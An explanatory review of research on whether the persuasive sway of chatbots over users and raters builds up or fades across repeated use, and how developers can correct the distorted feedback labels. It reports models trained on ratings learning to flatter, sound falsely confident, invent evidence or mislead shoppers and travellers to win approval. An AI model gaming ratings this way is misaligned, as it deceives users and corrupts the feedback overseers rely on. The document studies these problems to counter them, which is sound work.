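Participants grew more attached even as their enjoyment declined. Each week they reported being sadder when the conversations ended, and this sadness rose faster with the warm versions. The increase came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. After a month, those with warm versions were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in the future than those with cold versions. In a parallel experiment, where people had one conversation and answered the same question a month later, the warm versions made no detectable difference.

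This could reflect either accumulation or timing. The daily users answered soon after their last conversation, while any effect on the others had a month to fade. A single conversation might have produced the same 6 points if the researchers had asked the next day. To tell the two explanations apart, both groups would need to answer at the same interval after their last conversation.

What the developer records determines which of these trends reaches the training data. Ratings of how much people enjoyed the conversation would show the appeal of warmth shrinking. If the developer instead counted how often people came back, the signal might follow attachment, and the incentive to befriend users could persist or grow even after their enjoyment had declined.

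#### Growing trust over five days

People's opinion of a chatbot can improve over a shorter period. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. With each session, they rated it as more competent and more useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to follow its advice. The changes were small, between 0.08 and 0.19 standard deviations per session.

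Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to repeated exposure, not to the chatbot learning about its users. Some participants had a version that remembered earlier sessions or knew their answers to a long questionnaire, but ratings of competence, usefulness and closeness rose just as fast among those whose chatbot remembered nothing.

When someone rates single answers, this is a form of carry-over, because the same answer would get a slightly better rating on Friday than on Monday. It is less clear whether this counts as sway, since participants may have learned how to ask for advice and received better answers as a result. Everyone in the study also talked to a chatbot, so there is no comparison with people who only spent the week thinking about their relationships. Participants' ratings of how *appropriate* the responses were did not change, which suggests that they weren't becoming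 more generous about everything.

The rise over five days and the decline over four weeks don't necessarily conflict. The warm chatbot lost some of its appeal while the advisor gained credibility, and these may be separate processes. The advisor's ratings might also have leveled off or fallen if the study had continued.

#### Opinions after four weekly conversations

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, did not find the accumulation of sway that the simple formula predicts. By that formula, four weekly conversations would have about three times the effect of one. In their study, 770 Italian adults had four conversations, a week apart, about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and each person kept the same topic and AI model throughout. After every conversation, they rated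 on a 100-point scale how strongly they held to their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

People who began with strong convictions mostly kept them through all four weeks. Their answers about whether the conversation had changed their views varied more. So participants could feel that a conversation had influenced them and still hold the views they had stated at the start. Those who trusted AI models more tended to report more change.

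But the website gave participants good practice in resisting the model by suggesting replies that questioned it or told it that it was wrong. The study also had no control group, so it can't show how much the conversations changed anyone's views, and fewer than a third of the people invited completed all four sessions. This design can't support the title's claim that AI models can persuade *only* susceptible people. The results are still evidence against a steady weekly build-up large enough to overturn strong convictions.

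#### Losing practice at judging

Repeated use might also make people worse at judging quality. A confident tone would then win more comparisons, even if it swayed them no more than before.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot that argued for the correct verdict, and right afterwards judged new items without help. The chatbot improved their accuracy on the items they discussed by 21%, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

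The chatbot was meant to help, so persuasion in the wrong direction doesn't explain this. People may have got used to letting it do the work. The study was small, and each unaided test counted only four new items. Participants' accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session did not change significantly, which makes a lasting loss of skill less likely than a temporary loss of effort after an assisted session. But a temporary loss could be enough to corrupt the feedback of a rater who works through a long queue with AI help.

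### What decides between build-up and wear-out

None of these experiments shows persuasive effects multiplying from one exposure to the next, and two of them show an effect shrinking. The simple formula is therefore a poor guide to the effects of repeated exposure. However, the effects shrank for reasons that may not apply when people rate a model's output.

In the quiz, people became harder to mislead when they could see that the model was wrong, but not when the questions were difficult and they got no feedback. Many evaluators are in the second situation. A paid rater usually submits a label without finding out whether the answer was right. Ordinary users are more likely to find out because they act on what they read, as when a programmer sees the code fail. But people who ask about a historical event or a dispute with a friend may never learn that the answer was bad, and if they learn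 months later, they may not connect the mistake with the chatbot.

Even good feedback has to reveal errors often enough to keep people cautious. If a chatbot is right in 98 cases out of 100, people who check everything will correctly conclude that it is reliable, which makes them more likely to believe the two wrong answers.

When the same evaluators return, an attitude change can carry over from one session to the next, but the evaluators can also learn to resist the influence. If each evaluator rates one answer and leaves, neither can happen, and every label reflects the full influence of a first encounter. This is the worst case for the labels in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, because warmth was most appealing in the first conversation. A small team of contractors who rate outputs every day would have tired of the warmth sooner. But if an influence doesn't weaken with repetition, daily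 contact gives it the least time to fade between sessions.

Build-up and wear-out can also happen to different people at the same time. From the trends in each participant's ratings, Kirk and colleagues estimated that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and that 18% came to want it and like it less. People who lose interest in a commercial chatbot can stop using it, and so stop rating it. The remaining ratings will come increasingly from people it still influences, so the average rating could stay favorable even if most people who tried the chatbot had grown resistant.

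Finally, people learn to resist a particular approach, and training can change that approach. In all of these experiments, participants dealt with the same model throughout. Liu and colleagues suggest that repetition may have helped people to resist, because both AI models reused the same rhetorical patterns much more than the human persuaders did. Readers who notice such a pattern may recognize it as a tactic and discount it. A newer version of Claude counted the patterns, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

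If a developer keeps training on new ratings, answers that use a trick earn lower ratings once people tire of it, and training shifts the policy towards whatever still earns high ratings. That may be better answers, which the developer wants, or another trick that people haven't learned to recognize, like the doubts about traveling that replaced false booking confirmations in the experiment with simulated users.

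In the resistance example from the earlier table, each weekly exposure had 80% of the force of the last, and after 20 weeks the sway had fallen to 0.3 times a single effect. If the developer also released an update every four weeks, and each update restored the model's full force, the sway after 20 weeks would be about 3.5 times a single effect, more than ten times as much. Real updates may restore far less, since people who have learned to distrust a chatbot may also distrust the next version. To find out how much updates restore, researchers would have to retrain a model on its audience's ratings between sessions and bring the same people back.

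## When fading lets humans correct the signal

The strongest reason for optimism is that developers can change labels. An evaluator can fall for a persuasive answer without doing lasting harm, as long as developers replace the bad label with a better one before training or retrain the model afterwards.

Once the persuasion has faded, the same evaluators can judge the answers again. This is the only correction that depends on fading. Even if the persuasion lasted for years, new evaluators could judge the answers, users could find out how the advice turned out, and developers could discard suspect labels or return to an earlier model.

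### Relabeling after the sway has gone

In the earlier example of two answers about combining medicines, evaluators with a clear head would choose the correct answer in 73% of comparisons, but the wrong answer's confident tone brings this down to 38%. Suppose the developer waits until the sway has gone, collects new judgments on a randomly chosen share *f* of these comparisons, and replaces the old labels. The share of comparisons that the correct answer wins is then

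(1 − *f*) × 38% + *f* × 73%

This passes 50% when *f* is about 35%, so the developer can keep nearly two-thirds of the old labels and still get a reward model that ranks the answers correctly.

The difference in reward will be too small, though. After relabeling half the comparisons, it is 0.22 units instead of 1. With β at 0.1, the trained policy would favor the correct answer by about 9 to 1, compared with 22,026 to 1 if nobody had been swayed. Restoring the right order in a dataset of 1,000 comparisons takes 350 new labels if they replace the old ones, but about 530 if the old ones stay in the dataset.

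The second judgment has to wait until the sway falls below two-thirds of its original strength, because evaluators won't favor the correct answer before then. On the illustrative curve for political opinions, that would take about 12 days. A company that releases a new model every few months could wait that long. Cursor, which can ship a new version every five hours, could have trained more than 50 versions on the old labels by then.

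The developer also has to find the affected comparisons. Suppose sway has distorted 5,000 of the 100,000 comparisons in a dataset. If the developer can identify those 5,000, about 1,750 new judgments are enough. If it can't, it has to relabel 35,000 randomly chosen comparisons to reach as many of the distorted ones.

### The rereading problem

Few people can remember two answers well enough to compare them again 12 days later. They usually have to reread the answers, which may sway them a second time.

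How much relabeling the developer needs therefore depends on how much sway is present at the second judgment, whether it never faded or came back with rereading:

| Share of the original sway present | Correct answer's win rate in the new labels | Comparisons to relabel | New labels per 1,000 if the old ones stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 35% | 530 |
| 14% | 69% | 39% | 650 |
| One third | 62% | 50% | 1,000 |
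| Half | 56% | 66% | 1,970 |
| Two-thirds | 50% | 100%, for a tie | no number is enough |

If rereading brings back more than two-thirds of the sway, the new labels also favor the wrong answer, and collecting more of them doesn't help. The 14% row matches the share of the effect on political opinions that remained after five to ten months. Without rereading, that remaining effect would raise the required share only from 35% to 39%, so incomplete fading is a much smaller problem than rereading could be.

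The political experiments can't show how much rereading restores an answer's influence, because participants answered the follow-up questions about the policy without repeating the conversation. That probably depends on why the evaluator approved of the answer. A compliment may please people less the second time, but an invented statistic could be just as convincing as before if the evaluator still can't check it.

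A developer could have someone rewrite both answers in the same neutral tone before the second judgment. But rewriting can change the content, and the way an answer hedges may be part of what makes it good.

Giving evaluators more information is more promising. Suppose a pharmacist's note comes with the two answers and raises the difference in quality evaluators can see from 1 unit to 4. Even if rereading brings back the full 1.5 units of sway, they now choose the correct answer 92% of the time, and relabeling 22% of the comparisons is enough. Evaluators with the note can therefore do better while still swayed than they would without it after fully recovering.

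### People change their answers anyway

People's preferences between two answers are fairly unstable even when nobody is trying to persuade them, so a different rating the second time doesn't by itself show that the effect of persuasion has faded.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 59% where they had called it "slightly" better.

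Evaluators who chose their favorite 80% of the time, more or less at random, would also agree with themselves in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). The result therefore doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind. It may also count some people who called the second comparison a tie. (Other judgments seem steadier. When annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were, every repeat rating came within one point of the first on a five-point scale.)

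The researchers responded to the inconsistency by training and testing their reward model only on the strong preferences. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the effect of persuasion, because evaluators may be especially likely to call a very persuasive answer much better.

To detect sway, a developer has to look at which way choices move rather than how often they change. In the medicine example, if each judgment is an independent draw, evaluators would agree with their own earlier choice 53% of the time if the sway stayed at full strength and 44% of the time if it disappeared. A developer would need a large sample to notice that difference, but the correct answer's win rate would rise from 38% to 73% if the sway disappeared.

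### New evaluators

New evaluators have no carry-over because they have had no earlier contact with the model. Using them can restore the right order, but only in a narrow range of cases.

Suppose the wrong answer's tone is worth 0.8 units, and regular evaluators add another 0.4 because they have come to associate confidence with expertise. They will choose the correct answer 45% of the time, since its lead of 1 unit is smaller than the combined effect of 1.2. New evaluators are swayed only by the tone and choose the correct answer 55% of the time. But if the tone alone is worth 1.5 units, as in the original example, new evaluators choose the correct answer only 38% of the time, because they read the same persuasive text and its effect has had no time to fade.

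Replacing evaluators therefore addresses the renewal claim but not the timing claim. It can even make the labels worse when regular evaluators would have learned to resist the influence, as people did with the overly warm chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' study.

Asking new people a different question would help more. A pharmacist can say whether two medicines are safe together without reading either answer, and the developer can then check both answers against the pharmacist's judgment. The person whose judgment goes into training never reads the persuasive text. This works for questions that have a correct answer, if the developer is willing to pay specialists and consults them before training the reward model on the original labels.

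### Learning how the advice turned out

Specialists are expensive to hire, but people can sometimes recognize a bad answer without them after seeing its consequences. Liang and colleagues used this idea to design a training method meant to remove a model's incentive to make people too optimistic about its advice.

#### Rating after a simulated outcome

One remedy is to show evaluators an outcome before asking for the rating. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical, so a language model simulates them. After a conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, a second simulation determines whether the product meets the customer's needs, and then the evaluator rates the chatbot. This corrects the label before the developer stores it, so nobody has to find the error later.

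One language model can correct another even if the outcome it simulates is imperfect. If the simulator has no access to what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't improve its rating by influencing the simulator, and errors in the simulated outcome don't reward it for misleading people.

Liang and colleagues also calculated how far ahead an evaluator has to see. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the evaluator sees *N* steps of consequences, the measured difference between two policies is wrong by at most

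γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ)

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards span 1 unit, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The error shrinks quickly once evaluators see far enough, but a short look ahead guarantees little when much of the harm comes later. The proof also gives each person fixed preferences, so it covers mistaken predictions and not changes in what people want.

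#### What simulated training did

In their main test, a chatbot advised customers choosing among three products. It could see each product's price and eight features, though some features were marked as unspecified. Customers had to ask the chatbot for this information. Each customer needed one particular feature. The researchers scored the customer's *true utility* as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without that feature. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible choice scored 1.

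A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the customer, the evaluator and the outcomes. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 of its comparisons between pairs of conversations.

Training on immediate feedback left customers very satisfied with the wrong purchases. For Llama-2-7B trained against a reward model, the average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. When feedback came after a simulated outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Training directly on the labels with DPO gave similar results, with true utility of −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for feedback after a simulated outcome. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself.

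The comparisons came from a language model, which may be easier or harder to mislead than a person. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority always preferred the same chatbot as the model did. That supports the simulation, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and a majority vote doesn't show how often individuals disagreed.

#### What happened with 200 people

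The shopping experiment in the opening section tested two of these chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B, on real people. The full results also show how good their purchases were:

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

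Being asked twice can't explain the drop from 3.74 to 2.65, because people who used the other chatbot also gave two ratings and theirs stayed level. Immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had no significant correlation with true utility, so participants who were satisfied with it had not reliably made better purchases.

The median participant finished the whole study in 4 minutes and 54 seconds, so the drop reflects new information rather than fading. To measure fading as well, researchers would need another group to rate the chatbot again a week later without learning anything about the product.

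#### What an outcome leaves hidden

An outcome doesn't show what would have happened if the evaluator had chosen differently. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the \$950 model had them, although a \$770 model did too. The customer bought the \$950 model and it met their requirement, so the outcome gave them no reason to complain.

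Here the damage was small, since the purchase still had a true utility of 0.81. But a chatbot that learned to talk people out of good options could be harder to catch. People in the study who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating. Likewise, the simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot talked out of traveling would never arrive at a hotel to find they had no booking.

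### Ratings two days later

Outside the laboratory, people usually get new information as time passes. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people for two weeks with a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations. When a later email seemed related to a conversation, the extension asked them to rate that conversation again. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

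People changed their rating of the chatbot's trustworthiness in 40 of these pairs, and 32 of the changes were downward. Accuracy ratings changed less often, but 20 of the 23 changes were downward. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and this is weak evidence because the researchers tested five qualities. Ratings also had more room to fall than to rise if most of them started near the top of the scale.

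Participants mainly attributed the changes to things they had checked or tried. One asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and confidently told colleagues what it said, but a colleague then pointed out that the policy no longer existed. If fading works as it does for political opinions, it probably doesn't explain a drop after 44 hours, because 94% of the effect would remain at that point on the illustrative curve.

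One participant mentioned having had "more time to sit with it", but that person had also read several papers in the meantime, and they raised their rating. Extra time can make people either more or less confident in an answer.

The study also had the rereading problem, because the extension showed people the original question and answer again before the second rating. It also showed them a summary of what they had done since, which may have helped them judge the answer by its results. The repeated questions could also change people's judgment. One participant said the surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her. That awareness would be useful in a panel of evaluators, but ordinary users don't fill in a survey about every conversation.

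### Tasks without a clear outcome

Hindsight ratings work best when an error is noticeable soon and the user can tell what caused it, as when a program crashes. Medical advice is harder to judge by its results, because a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway.

When people learn how advice turned out, their ratings can reflect it. In feedback from users of Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that approval was well below average in conversations where users had apparently acted on its advice against their own values, but above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Most users in the second group kept those beliefs, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators.

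Some of this difference arises because the researchers often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it lower. But the comparison still shows a limit to correction by users. They can press thumbs-down if they regret sending a message, but they have no reason to do so if they still believe a false theory.

Riskier conversations were also more common in areas where outcomes tend to be unclear. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 5% in healthcare and under 1% in software development. This suggests that the easiest labels to correct are not the ones most exposed to this kind of influence. The low figure for software doesn't show that programmers catch most errors, because Sharma and colleagues were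 looking for personal and value-laden advice.

Accuracy feedback could close part of the gap, since it made confident participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment much harder to mislead. But giving that feedback requires knowing the right answer. When nobody knows it, a developer can wait for people to recover but can't easily tell when they have.

### Rewarding satisfaction that lasts

If immediate ratings are unreliable, a developer could train on later ones or give more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o episode.

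*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) instead uses an immediate signal that tracks long-term behavior. It trains a reward model to predict when users will give a response a "Love" reaction, a signal chosen partly because it correlated with users continuing to use the product. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95. But the paper warns that this reward would mostly favor a positive tone if used alone, and combines it with separate checks, including one for factual accuracy.

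A correlation with continued use doesn't show that people still approve of the answers they received. People can grow attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less, as they did in Kirk and colleagues' study.

Training on later judgments reduces the reward for influence that fades, but it also gives an advantage to influence that lasts. Suppose flattery raises one answer's rating by 1.5 units, of which 10% remains after a week, and invented evidence raises another's by 1.2 units, of which 90% remains. Flattery adds more to the immediate rating, but a week later the invented evidence still adds 1.08 units and the flattery only 0.15.

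Carroll and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction could learn to soothe her worries about her health instead, because that would leave her more satisfied. She would end up eating badly and be truly satisfied, so her later ratings would not show a problem, even though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

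"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that, in many situations, the best policy was to do nothing. Collecting the rating later is therefore not a general solution, though it could still help where the main problem is flattery whose effect soon fades.

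### Discarding labels and rolling back

A developer that can't repair its labels can discard some of them. Suppose 80% of the comparisons in the medicine example come from evaluators who were fully swayed and 20% from evaluators who were not swayed at all. The correct answer then wins about 45% of comparisons. Discarding labels at random leaves this figure unchanged. To raise it to 50%, the developer has to discard more than half of the swayed labels and keep all the others, so it needs to know which labels came from swayed evaluators.

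It's easier to drop a whole source of feedback, such as every thumbs rating from a certain period, than to identify the swayed labels within it. But this also discards useful complaints.

Neither step changes a model that has already trained on the labels. The developer also has to retrain it, and the result depends heavily on which policy the retraining starts from. In the medicine example, with β at 0.1, the flawed policy favors the wrong answer by 148 to 1. If the developer corrects half the labels and retrains from the original reference policy, the new policy favors the correct answer by about 9 to 1. If the developer instead continues from the flawed policy and uses it as the new reference, the wrong answer still leads by about 17 to 1, even though the reward model now ranks the answers correctly.

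A developer that updates its model continuously therefore needs to keep a copy that predates the bad labels and a way to correct those labels. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within days because it still had the previous version. But if a developer restores an old model without correcting the labels, the next round of training can teach it the same behavior again.
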